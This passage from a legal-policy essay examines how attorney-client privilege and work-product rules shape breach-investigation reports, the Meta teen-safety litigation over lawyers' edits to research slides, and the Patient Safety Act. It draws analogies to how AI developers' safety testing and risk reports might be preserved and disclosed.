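Lawyers had a different worry about written recommendations, which could become evidence of negligence if the client did not follow them all. One described a client that makes only three of the nine repairs an investigator suggests and is later attacked through one of the other six gaps. Some lawyers also dismissed the recommendations as boilerplate meant to sell more services. Many thought it was enough to pass them on by telephone or in a lawyer's memo. Investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block over the telephone, and that the employee who takes the call may soon leave. Others said that without written recommendations, IT staff lose a document they could have used to ask management for money. Two lawyers did have recommendations written down, one because a judge might take their absence as an attempt to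 hide information.

### Controlling who talks to whom

The strictest lawyers required investigators to copy them on every email. Most let investigators ask the client's staff directly for logs or access, but wanted to join any conversation about how the company had set up its defences. They also kept strategic discussion within what they called a "control group" of senior decision-makers. The employees who knew the systems best would often join a call, answer questions and then leave. The lawyers got the information that *Upjohn* was meant to help them obtain from lower-level employees, but those employees might never learn what the investigation had concluded.

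Several investigators said these restrictions made their work slower and worse. One complained that short-lived evidence could disappear while requests went through the lawyers. Investigators also depended on the law firms for business. Some firms handle thousands of breaches a year, mostly referred by insurers, and an investigator who annoys one of these firms can lose a large share of future work. Investigators were therefore wary of proposing tests beyond those the lawyers had ordered. An outside company that tests AI models would have the same reason not to suggest extra tests if it got most of its work through law firms.

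Insurers almost never received written findings. One broker said lawyers would show slides during a call and refuse to let anyone photograph them. An underwriter who rebuilt a ransomware pricing model after heavy losses in 2020 admitted that the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data". Insurers tolerated this partly because they would have to pay if a disclosed report helped someone win a lawsuit, and partly because many did not know how to read one. Lawyers also resisted outside auditors' requests, although the D.C. Circuit had held in *Deloitte* that showing work product to an auditor does not waive protection.

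The caution about sharing has some basis. The Legal Intelligencer describes a 2023 ruling that a company lost work-product protection for its investigators' full report after giving outsiders a shorter version. The company lost protection because those outsiders might themselves sue it and the shorter version revealed the full report's methods and findings.

Regulators' power affected how much cooperation they got. Many lawyers saw no point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought either lacked the staff to prosecute or would punish a company even if it cooperated. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission because clients had to deal with it on other matters. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted because it could threaten to revoke a licence. Another regulator insisted that the company's IT staff join calls, and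 said that an executive summary was enough to establish whether the company had broken the law. It had mostly stopped asking for full reports because "most of the time they're not writing a report, and that's a shame."

### Risk assessments before a breach

Companies also pay outsiders to test their defences before any breach. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection usually applies to this work, because routine testing is not legal advice and a company can hardly anticipate a lawsuit over a breach that has not happened. When the insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, the court called them "normal business functions", even though Premera had put its lawyers in charge of them.

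Some lawyers nevertheless edited these assessments or kept them from the client. One said that lawyers often "toned down" assessments and never passed on particularly negative ones. Another received a report full of red warnings and told the testers to leave it as a draft. A third removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". The lawyers argued that testers exaggerate dangers to sell repairs, and some probably do. But a company that never receives a negative assessment cannot judge whether the tester exaggerated.

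Most interviewees did not think that the lack of privilege stopped companies from testing. They said that preventing a breach was worth far more to a company than avoiding the risk that somebody would later use the test results against it. The courts in *Upjohn* and *Kellogg Brown & Root* predicted that companies would investigate less without the privilege, but companies in this field apparently kept testing without much protection, though some lawyers worried that assessments would be less frank. The researchers treat the editing as a limited problem and focus on what happens after a breach. The editing may matter more for AI safety documents, because a developer's evaluation of a model before release is much closer to a security assessment than to a breach investigation.

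### What the interviews can establish

The study does not measure security. That would require comparing companies that received written reports with similar companies that did not, and counting how many in each group suffered another breach or left known gaps open. The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot give definitive evidence of how common a practice is or what causes it. Their claim that banning reports will "dramatically impair" companies' ability to prevent attacks therefore goes further than their evidence, as does the article's title.

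The interviews are better evidence of what lawyers do than of the consequences. The lawyers described their own conduct, often unflatteringly, and the investigators they work with gave similar accounts. But investigators earn money by writing reports and recommending repairs, so they are not neutral about whether a missing report does harm. Still, almost everyone interviewed, including the lawyers, accepted that a company without a written record would find it harder to reconstruct what had happened.

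The claim that the Capital One ruling caused the change also relies on lawyers' recollections. Several said their new practice began with the ruling, and one said that the courts "no longer respect privilege on the report, therefore we're not creating the report." But lawyers who run internal investigations had long preferred oral reports, so the ruling probably sped up an existing habit. The researchers describe its effect on unwritten reports the same way.

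### How an order to produce can reduce the record

Trenga's order gave one report to one group of customers. If the lawyer who gave the 75 percent estimates is typical, which nobody has shown, 100 breaches would once have produced about 75 reports and would now produce 25 or fewer. Few of the missing reports would have reached an opponent in court, because most breaches lead to no lawsuit and many lawsuits end before discovery. The main losers are the companies' own technical staff, who would have read the reports without a court order.

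A judge deciding one dispute can't do much about this. The report already exists, and ordering its production helps the people who are suing. But the ruling also gives other companies' lawyers a reason to avoid having such reports written. One lawyer told the researchers that when opponents ask for a report, it is much easier to say "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

Schwarcz and colleagues put most of the blame on uncertainty, since courts weigh many factors and even a sophisticated law firm guessed wrong. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent (2025) relays advice from lawyers at Greenberg Traurig to assume that privilege will not cover any communications with a forensic company. But certainty alone would not persuade lawyers to allow reports again, because a clear rule that opponents can obtain every report would give them at least as much reason to prevent one. They would allow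 reports only if they could rely on the protection or if the law required the record.

Even reliable protection would not be enough if it still depended on lawyers, because they would continue to restrict the distribution of breach reports and leave out recommendations to secure the privilege.

Plaintiffs can sometimes reconstruct what a missing report would have contained. Anderson noted that the customers could get event logs and network diagrams from Capital One and have their own expert analyse them. An AI developer's prompts and model outputs could serve the same purpose, but only if the developer had run the test and kept the results.

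### Confidentiality without lawyers, and evidence by law

Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating the response to a breach from the process of holding the company accountable. Legislators would create a privilege for incident response that a breach would trigger, whether or not a lawyer took part. It would cover outside investigators and messages among the company's own technical staff. A company could show the material to an insurer, auditor or regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else. Companies could then choose whoever was best at running the response, write everything down and circulate it.

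They also suggest a rule modelled on Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which generally stops a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault. Under a similar rule for breaches, a company could turn on a missing security control the day after a breach without its opponents using the change as evidence of fault.

In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified evidence. The more modest version builds on a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. These reports describe the systems affected, the dates, the weaknesses the attackers used and the defences in place. The researchers would extend this duty to all severe incidents. They warn that the company would still decide what to collect, so "all analyses not run and data not collected are lost to time."

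Their more ambitious version would collect evidence separately from the breach response. Private companies or independent technology providers would preserve server logs, copies of disks and other files, and plaintiffs would receive them in discovery. Software might also turn the raw data into a standard report, since many plaintiffs and regulators could not analyse the data themselves. The payment card companies already do something like this when they require a certified investigator.

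The proposal would deny plaintiffs some evidence they can now get. Suppose an engineer emails a colleague, the day after a breach, that managers had refused for a year to fix the server. The company would normally have to produce that email today, but could withhold it under the new privilege. A plaintiff could still ask the managers under oath what they had known, but she would have to know to ask, and she would not learn that from the server's logs. The required evidence would be much more useful for establishing how the attackers got in than for establishing who had been warned.

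The privilege might also change lawyers' behaviour less than the researchers hope. Interviewees said they also withheld reports because someone might leak them, an insurer might refuse to pay, or a regulator might open an investigation. Even if the privilege survives disclosure to a regulator, the regulator can still act on what it reads. The researchers suspect some law firms exaggerate the risk of lawsuits because doing so keeps lawyers in charge of breach response. If so, those firms would have a motive to find new reasons for caution.

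Another risk is that a legislature might pass only the privilege, because companies would lobby for it and against the duty to disclose. The researchers warn that the privilege alone could weaken accountability, so a legislature would do better to enact the duty first, or both together.

The proposal excludes work done before a breach. Two earlier proposals would have protected that work too, one by the law professor Jeff Kosseff in 2016 and one by a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research body, in 2020. Schwarcz and colleagues object that this would hide what a company knew about its weaknesses while it could still have fixed them. They also found little evidence that fear of disclosure was discouraging the work. By analogy, their findings lend some support to a privilege for investigating an AI incident after it has happened, if the law also requires the developer to preserve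 and hand over specified logs. The findings lend much less support to a privilege for testing a model before release, including red-teaming, which some proposals would protect.

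## Meta's research on teenagers and its lawyers' edits

In-house lawyers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, edited a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached the head of Instagram. Employees discussed those edits, and earlier advice about research, in messages that Meta later tried to withhold. A judge in Washington read four of the documents and found probable cause to believe that the lawyers' advice had furthered a crime, a fraud or other misconduct. Two California courts considered the same four documents and rejected that conclusion. Another federal judge then held, during a trial, that parts of one chat had never been legal advice.

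The lawsuits followed a 2021 Wall Street Journal series, the Facebook Files, which reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. In October 2022, federal courts gathered many of the cases into a multidistrict litigation in Oakland, California, in which one judge handles the shared work before trial. A year later 29 states sued there too, and the District of Columbia sued in its own local court. Similar cases went ahead in Los Angeles. Stanford Law School's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial* explains that the central question in the states' case was whether Meta had deceived the public by saying its platforms were safe for teenagers when its own research indicated otherwise. What the researchers wrote, and what lawyers told them to remove, was therefore important evidence.

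### The four documents

Meta began giving documents to the District in January 2024. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers noticed four that seemed to repeat legal advice, and they alerted Meta. Meta then clawed them back, demanding their return as privileged. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they were not privileged, and she read them in camera (privately).

The four documents date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023. In each, employees pass on or discuss what lawyers had told them, so the judges read much of the advice second-hand. Williams described the documents in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled discovery disputes in the federal litigation, examined them separately. Berman quotes Kang's ruling at length in *An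 Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*.

| Document | Williams's description | Kang's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them | Employees discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but apparently kept the original language in the end |
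| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits | Employees discussed redesigning MYST; the two redacted messages did not mention altering or destroying evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several changes to the slides, and the slides did change |

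The two descriptions are compatible, since Williams focused on what the lawyers had advised and why, while Kang wanted to know what had happened to the documents afterwards.

### Probable cause in the District of Columbia

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments. She thought Meta's privilege log was inadequate, but both sides seemed to agree that the documents contained privileged communications, so she assumed they did. The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then hides it if it dislikes the implications. Researchers had also given testimony that, according to the District, contradicted their messages. Williams found no waiver, because the executive was not seeking an advantage in litigation and no witness had revealed specific advice. On that reasoning,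 a company that publicly denies hiding research can still withhold legal advice to hide it.

The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Under the District's law, it had to show probable cause that Meta had consulted lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Williams followed earlier decisions that extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research while the multidistrict litigation was under way. The earliest message came about five weeks after it began.

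On 23 October 2025 Williams found probable cause to believe Meta had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its potential liability. She gave the company a week to hand over the documents. In a footnote she said she had not decided whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit any misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) also notes that the ruling left this open. The question matters for the first two documents because the researchers apparently did not make the change.

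The timing supports Williams's finding, since a company already facing a lawsuit has a duty to preserve evidence. But she did not explain how a court should distinguish obfuscation from ordinary legal caution. She also did not ask whether the original versions still existed. If they did, the editing might have hidden very little from a court.

Meta asked Williams to reconsider and offered sworn statements from the employees concerned. MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order* (2025) quotes the District's reply that "the cat is out of the bag". Williams refused Meta's request on 5 January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports her remark that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages.

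In her second decision, Williams declined to consider the sworn statements and gave a new reason for her ruling, according to the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta's appeal. The new reason was that the messages, taken as true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud". This reason suits the District's claim better, because the District had sued under a consumer protection law. But the exception requires that a message helped somebody commit a fraud, and a message can be evidence of a fraud without having helped. The business groups objected that Williams had not connected the internal messages to any false statement to the public. Her reasoning would be more convincing if she had shown, for example, that Meta made a public claim about safety after its lawyers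 had removed a contrary finding.

Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest local court, for a writ of mandamus. The federal D.C. Circuit, a separate court, had granted the same kind of writ to Kellogg Brown & Root. The Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition on 16 July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Meta could succeed "only if the record clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that the company had used lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The court therefore left Williams's orders in force without endorsing her reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) correctly describes the holding as a finding that any error was not clear and indisputable, though it has an interest in reading the decision narrowly.

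### Kang and the surviving drafts

Kang considered only the narrower question of whether Meta's lawyers had encouraged spoliation, the destruction or improper alteration of evidence, because that was what the federal plaintiffs had argued. A California lawyer may not advise a client to alter evidence unlawfully, and falsifying evidence is a crime. Kang accepted that a company could lose privilege over advice to destroy a document or change it irreversibly.

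He found that this had not happened. Meta had already produced seven versions of the MYST study, and it confirmed that it still had the versions of the study proposal, planning documents and slides from before the lawyers gave their advice. He reasoned that anybody could find the changes by "simple comparison of the text of the various versions". He let Meta keep the lawyers' advice secret but ordered it to produce the versions from before and after that advice. The plaintiffs could ask again if Meta failed to do so or if the earlier versions did not exist, because his ruling assumed that both sets would be available to compare.

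Kang acknowledged that he and Williams had reached different conclusions, and he attributed this partly to the law. The Chamber and NetChoice cite a Ninth Circuit decision that requires the party invoking the exception to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), which is a higher standard than probable cause. Kang also considered the sworn statements that Williams had refused. But the definition of the misconduct probably mattered more than either difference. A surviving draft almost fully rebuts a charge of losing evidence, but it helps the company much less against a charge of obscuring its liability, particularly when nobody outside the company has seen the draft.

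Meta had kept the earlier versions of the proposal, the planning documents and the slides, but it had not produced them before Kang's ruling, and nobody outside the company had seen them. Perhaps no plaintiff had asked for every draft, but a plaintiff would hardly know which drafts to compare without a sign that lawyers had intervened. In this case, that sign came from the messages Meta was trying to withhold.

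Kang ruled on the four documents on 12 January 2026, and Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported the decision two days later. On 18 May he issued a separate order, which was unsealed on 2 June. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he again rejected the state attorneys general's crime-fraud argument and told Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck. If that was the deck in Document 4, the plaintiffs needed a second order to get it.

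The long ruling that Berman quotes is dated 5 June, but it is probably the public version of the January order rather than a third decision. It contains a sentence that the business groups quoted from that order in January. Kang also wrote that Meta might "imminently" have to hand over the documents in Washington, which fits an order written in the days after Williams's second ruling.

On 15 January, three days after Kang's first order, the Los Angeles court also refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. The Chamber and NetChoice quote the court as holding that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish the findings. The protection lasts as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. An opponent can still tell a jury what the research found, how the company described it and that the company did not publish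 it, but cannot see the advice that may have led to those choices.

This works reasonably well for a finished study that a company kept to itself, but much less well if lawyers steered the research beforehand, as they did in the tobacco industry.

### Reports "A" and "A1"

The states' case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had held Apple in contempt the year before. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case. The states planned to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that his testimony would reveal privileged advice.

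On 21 August Gonzalez Rogers refused to block all of the testimony and said she would consider each communication separately. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer "commenting on ongoing research" gives business advice, which the privilege does not protect. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said. She applied the Ninth Circuit's primary-purpose test and thought communications about ongoing research mainly served the business.

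Her approach avoids the crime-fraud exception. If the advice was never privileged, a court need not decide whether anybody committed a fraud or whether the drafts survive. Gehan had used similar reasoning for some of the tobacco papers. Williams did not consider whether the messages were privileged because she assumed they were.

Gonzalez Rogers also explained what could happen when a lawyer's message is privileged. Suppose a researcher writes a report called "A", a lawyer tells him in a privileged message to change it, and the company publishes a revised version, "A1". The message can stay secret, but the researcher "can testify as to what was in A, assuming it doesn't concern something legal". David Levine, a law professor, told the newspaper that this lets a jury hear the facts without exposing the advice. Kang's order to produce both versions has much the same effect through documents,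 whereas Gonzalez Rogers's approach needs a witness who remembers the first report and is willing to talk about it.

Gonzalez Rogers sided with Meta on one exhibit, holding that it consisted entirely of a Meta lawyer's legal opinion and was protected. She also doubted that Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the states were suing over social media. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had restricted his testimony in a Los Angeles case, but Gonzalez Rogers attributed that restriction to California's different standard for privilege.

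Her view of ongoing research is debatable. A researcher may write a set of slides for a business purpose while the lawyer who edits them is thinking about a lawsuit. The lawyer's comments look like business advice if a judge asks why the slides exist, but like legal advice if the judge asks why the lawyer wanted a change. Under Kavanaugh's significant-purpose test, the comments would probably be privileged. Levine described the line between the two as a "judgment call".

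### What lawyers removed from the slides

During a break in the trial on Monday 24 August, the states asked Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta re-review all its privilege claims. According to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*, they argued that Meta could not have described the wrong standard in only one document. The next day she overruled Kang on parts of a chat dated 7 July 2023, holding that Meta had redacted business advice. Meta's lawyer Ashley Simonsen protested, but the states obtained the full text that day and showed it to the jury. The chat is almost certainly Document 4, since the date, the subject and the phrase "buttoned up" all match.

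MLex (2026), a legal news service, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Instagram's well-being team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. A company lawyer began to edit them, and at least five more joined her. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to say they "care deeply" about it.

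The team was unhappy with the edits. Francesco Fogu, a design director, wrote that they "could change the outcome of the discussions" and asked whether the legal department wanted to stop the team from sharing the slides at all. Meagan Palatino, a colleague, guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. Another colleague wrote that the aim was to avoid "more facebook files". These were employees' interpretations. An instruction from an in-house lawyer, which Palatino copied into the chat, is much better evidence of the lawyers' purpose. The lawyer wanted the deck "buttoned up" so that it created no "litigation exposure risk" for Eulenstein or Mosseri.

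Mosseri testified that "this is all news to me". He said he had never encouraged people to bring him less information, and that legal review was meant to give executives the best information possible. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he said it "makes sense" that the authors would want to be sure the slides were accurate and truthful. According to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026), he did not know why anyone would remove information before it reached him. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* recounts that he also conceded a lawyer would be less qualified to do design work than a product designer. Accuracy is a good reason to check a figure, but the lawyer's instruction was about litigation exposure.

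Meta's best answer came from Fogu, who testified that if the team took something out of the beginning of the deck, "we made sure to have it later in the deck". Mosseri may therefore have seen the figures. Fogu added that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. He was less convincing when he said that "worried" and "caring deeply" meant the same thing, because he had treated the lawyers' changes as serious in a 2023 message.

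The evidence shows that lawyers removed safety data from at least part of a presentation to reduce legal risk. It does not show whether Mosseri knew the figures anyway, or whether he would have acted sooner if they had been on the first slides. Comparing the deck he was shown with the earliest draft could answer the first question but not the second.

### The settlement

The trial ended the following day, 26 August, when state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion, about 8 percent of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also agreed to cap the time children can spend on Facebook and Instagram each day, stop push notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks and parental controls. Sorace (2026), in *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook,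 Instagram addict children*, gives a maximum of $17.1 billion and mentions only the 29 states that sued together. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta had reasons to settle besides the chat. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* credits the states' lawyers with changing their strategy during the trial, and suggests the settlement might not have happened otherwise. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify, and more states' cases were waiting for trial. Meta had also estimated the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion in a court filing, before lowering its estimate to about $200 billion. The agreement with 47 states was announced the morning after Mosseri began testifying,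 which suggests that the two sides were negotiating before the jury saw the chat.

Because of the settlement, an appeals court is unlikely to review Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on the chat. Private plaintiffs are still fighting Meta over privilege. In September a federal judge in California ordered the company to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv". The hats may have been only a joke, and the order does not mean the claims were wrong.

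### Careful wording and missing figures

Meta denies that its lawyers had findings deleted. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, Meta's evidence was that its lawyers never advised the people in the chats to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". Kang's findings support part of this, since the earlier versions survived. But the rest is hard to reconcile with the July 2023 chat, unless "research data" means only the original dataset and not the figures on a slide. Even if the company keeps the original data, executives may not see a figure that was removed from a slide.

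The business groups argued more generally that lawyers routinely review drafts to catch wording that an opponent could distort. An employee may present speculation as the company's conclusion, or write "this is negligence" without knowing the term's legal meaning. Lawyers' advice on such wording makes it a little harder to prove a case against the company. If that were enough for misconduct, the crime-fraud exception would cover much of what company lawyers do every day. Companies might then stop consulting lawyers about documents and censor themselves more heavily. Lawyers for Civil Justice, another group that supported Meta, similarly argued in *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* that the exception requires evidence that the client retained a lawyer to further a crime or fraud.

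This is a good objection to Williams's first ruling. Her idea of obfuscation has no obvious limit, and it could cover an AI developer's lawyer who asked an engineer to delete the word "reckless". But the objection is a poor description of the edits to the slides, because "2.5 times the rate" is not loose language. If the lawyers thought an executive or a jury might misunderstand the figure, they could have explained how the researchers measured it, or added that exposure to such content does not prove harm. And "care deeply" is vaguer than "worried". The business groups filed their brief seven months before the full chat came out in court, so they could not have addressed these details.

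The advice could do damage whether or not it was privileged. An executive who sees only the edited slides may approve a weaker safeguard or postpone one. He can later testify truthfully that he did not know how bad the numbers were, which helps a company accused of hiding what its leaders knew. A court can order the company to produce the original slides, but perhaps only years after the decision was made. At Instagram the lawyers had the facts, which the privilege upheld in *Upjohn* is meant to ensure, but at least one of them wanted to limit what reached the people in charge. Lawyers could similarly limit what an AI developer's chief executive sees before approving a mandated risk report, so a regulator would need to find out what the engineers had written before the lawyers saw it.

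The jury in Oakland also saw a Meta document about regulatory orders, which stated that the company sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Fogu was listed as its lead author but could not remember writing it. The document was unrelated to the slides, but a company with that attitude would probably give a regulator only the figures a law specifically required.

### Comparing drafts as a remedy

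Suppose an engineer writes in a draft that a model's safeguard failed 15 of 100 tests, up from 6 of 100 for the previous model. After legal review, the version sent to the chief executive says only that the team "continues to strengthen" the safeguard. No court has ruled on a case like this, but the Meta rulings suggest how each judge might handle it. Kang would order the developer to produce both versions and would probably leave the lawyer's comments privileged. Gonzalez Rogers would let the engineer testify about the 15 failures and might find that the comments were only business advice. The Los Angeles court would let an opponent tell the jury that the figures were removed, but not what the lawyer said about them.

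In each case the opponent gets the facts without the legal advice, which is better than either Williams's ruling or complete secrecy. It also requires no accusation of fraud, so a judge can order a comparison even when the lawyer acted in good faith and the edit was sensible. The developer can then explain why it made the change.

Comparing versions reveals a lawyer's changes only if someone wrote a draft before the lawyer gave the advice. Three of the four Meta documents concerned the design of a study. If a lawyer has a question removed from a survey, the comparison will show the missing question, but not how teenagers would have answered it. A company might also argue that its researchers wrote the first draft to get legal advice, which would make the draft itself privileged. That would have been difficult for Meta, whose team had written its slides for a meeting with executives.

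Kang's order may also lead lawyers to comment earlier or by telephone, now that they know a judge can order both versions produced. Breach lawyers similarly put less in writing after the Capital One ruling. A rule requiring developers to keep every draft would give engineers a similar reason to write cautiously from the start, unless it also specified which results the first draft had to contain.

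Comparison is also slow. The lawyers edited the slides in July 2023, and a jury learned what they had removed in August 2026. Companies could avoid much of the problem if lawyers put their comments in a separate memo and left the researchers' figures alone. If Meta's lawyers had done this, Mosseri would have received both the exposure rates and a warning about the legal risk, and Meta would have had a much stronger claim to privilege over the warning.

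## Hospital and bank laws that separate facts from advice

In the Meta litigation, judges had to separate researchers' findings from lawyers' advice years after the documents were written. A legislature can set the rules for separating them in advance. Congress lets hospitals keep their analysis of medical mistakes secret, but not the records that other laws require. Its rule for banks instead lets them show their lawyers' advice to a government examiner without losing privilege against anyone else. Congress wrote neither statute with AI in mind, so any lesson for AI safety testing is an analogy.

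### What the Patient Safety Act protects

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, estimated that up to 98,000 Americans died each year from medical errors. It blamed most of the errors on faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals could learn from each other's mistakes only by recording and sharing them, but they feared that patients' lawyers would obtain the reports. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act set up patient safety organisations, outside bodies that collect reports from several hospitals or other providers, look for patterns and send back advice. Joining is voluntary, and health insurers cannot run these organisations.

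The privilege covers "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines this to include data, reports, analyses and spoken statements that could improve care, if a hospital prepared them for a patient safety organisation and reported them to it. The definition also includes the organisation's own work and anything that reveals deliberations within the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, its internal process for collecting this information. No lawyer has to be involved, as with the breach-response privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues proposed, so there is one less reason to send an engineer's or a nurse's report through the legal department.

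The protection is stronger than any that lawyers can offer. Under the U.S. Code, neither a court nor a regulator can subpoena the material, and nobody can use it to discipline a doctor before a state professional board. Substantial need does not overcome the privilege in civil cases, as it can for facts protected as work product. A judge may release material for a criminal case after finding, in camera, that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case and that no other source is reasonably available. A hospital may also show the material to its accrediting body or, in some cases, to the Food and Drug Administration without waiving the privilege. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks material that identifies a provider faces a fine.

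Congress left two large categories of information outside the protection. The first is a patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, and "any other original patient or provider record". The second is information that the hospital collects, keeps or develops separately from its evaluation system. Sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organisation does not make the original secret.

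If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug, the patient's lawyer can obtain the chart entry and any incident form that state law requires the hospital to keep. If the hospital then prepares an analysis for its patient safety organisation and finds that two drugs had nearly identical labels, it can withhold the analysis, but the lawyer can still photograph the labels and question the nurse.

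### Records that another law requires

The statute does not define an "original provider record", and some hospitals took advantage of that. The Department of Health and Human Services' guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) describes two apparent abuses. Some hospitals kept a legally required record only inside the protected system and then refused to disclose it. Others wrote the record outside the system, put a copy inside, destroyed the original and claimed privilege over the copy.

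HHS answered that a record required by federal, state or local health authorities is never protected, wherever the hospital keeps it. A duplicate inside the system can be protected while the original exists outside, but the duplicate loses its protection if the original disappears while the hospital is still required to keep it. HHS admitted that this loss of protection reversed its earlier view. Analysis that staff carry out inside the system stays protected, including the facts they extract from the form.

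Whether a document is protected therefore depends more on its purpose than on its subject. A list of the staff on duty when something went wrong is open to disclosure if it comes from the ordinary rota, but the same names may be protected if the hospital first assembled them so that a patient safety organisation could study staffing levels.

A hospital may not know in advance whether a regulator will want a piece of information. HHS lets it place the information in the protected system and remove it later, recording the date, as long as it has not yet sent the information to the patient safety organisation. Once it has sent the information, it must produce the answer again from unprotected sources. The Federal Register (2008), in the preamble to the rule implementing the Act, had already explained that doing an analysis under protection does not excuse a provider from doing a similar one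 outside the protected system if another law requires it. The provider may have to do the same work twice, but the regulator can still get the analysis it needs.

According to a footnote in the guidance, if a statute requires a hospital only to submit a report, and not to keep it, the duty ends on submission. A form the hospital later collects inside the protected system can then be privileged. The state would have its copy, but HHS notes that some states, such as Pennsylvania and Maine, keep the reports they receive confidential. To keep test results available to others, an AI law would have to require developers to keep them as well as file them.

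### The Kentucky cases

Courts had begun to disagree about required records before HHS issued its guidance. Luvetta Goff died in January 2011 from complications of back surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and a surgical nurse filed a report the same day. All incident reports at the hospital went through one web-based system, which forwarded them to a patient safety organisation every 45 days. When Goff's estate asked for the nurse's report, the surgeons claimed the federal privilege.

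In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Justice Scott (2014) rejected a lower appeals court's decision to protect only "self-examining analysis". The lower court had based that limit partly on a Senate report on an earlier bill that never passed. But Kentucky's regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports, and Scott thought a hospital could not make that information secret by entering it into a different database. He told the trial judge to review the material in camera and separate what an incident report normally contains from anything privileged.

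Only two other justices fully joined Scott's opinion. The two dissenters agreed that patients were entitled to the required information. They objected to judges searching through the protected system to find it, because hospitals would then stop putting candid material there. They wanted the hospital to produce the record from its ordinary files instead.

The same court reached a compromise two years later, in a suit over the death of Eva Agee after keyhole surgery. The trial judge had protected only documents created for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organisation. Justice Keller (2016), in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, replaced that test with one that depends on whether the hospital has met its state reporting duties. If the hospital proves that it has, the judge has no reason to review the documents in the protected system. If it has not, the judge reviews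 them and releases the information that the state reports would usually contain.

This is a better rule than either side proposed in *Tibbs*. A hospital can keep its analysis private by writing the public record properly, and it risks having to disclose the analysis if it skips the record. The rule's weakness is that a judge has to know what a required report "usually" contains. That is easy to determine when the report is a printed form, but it would be hard if a statute asked an AI developer only for a "summary" of its risk assessments.

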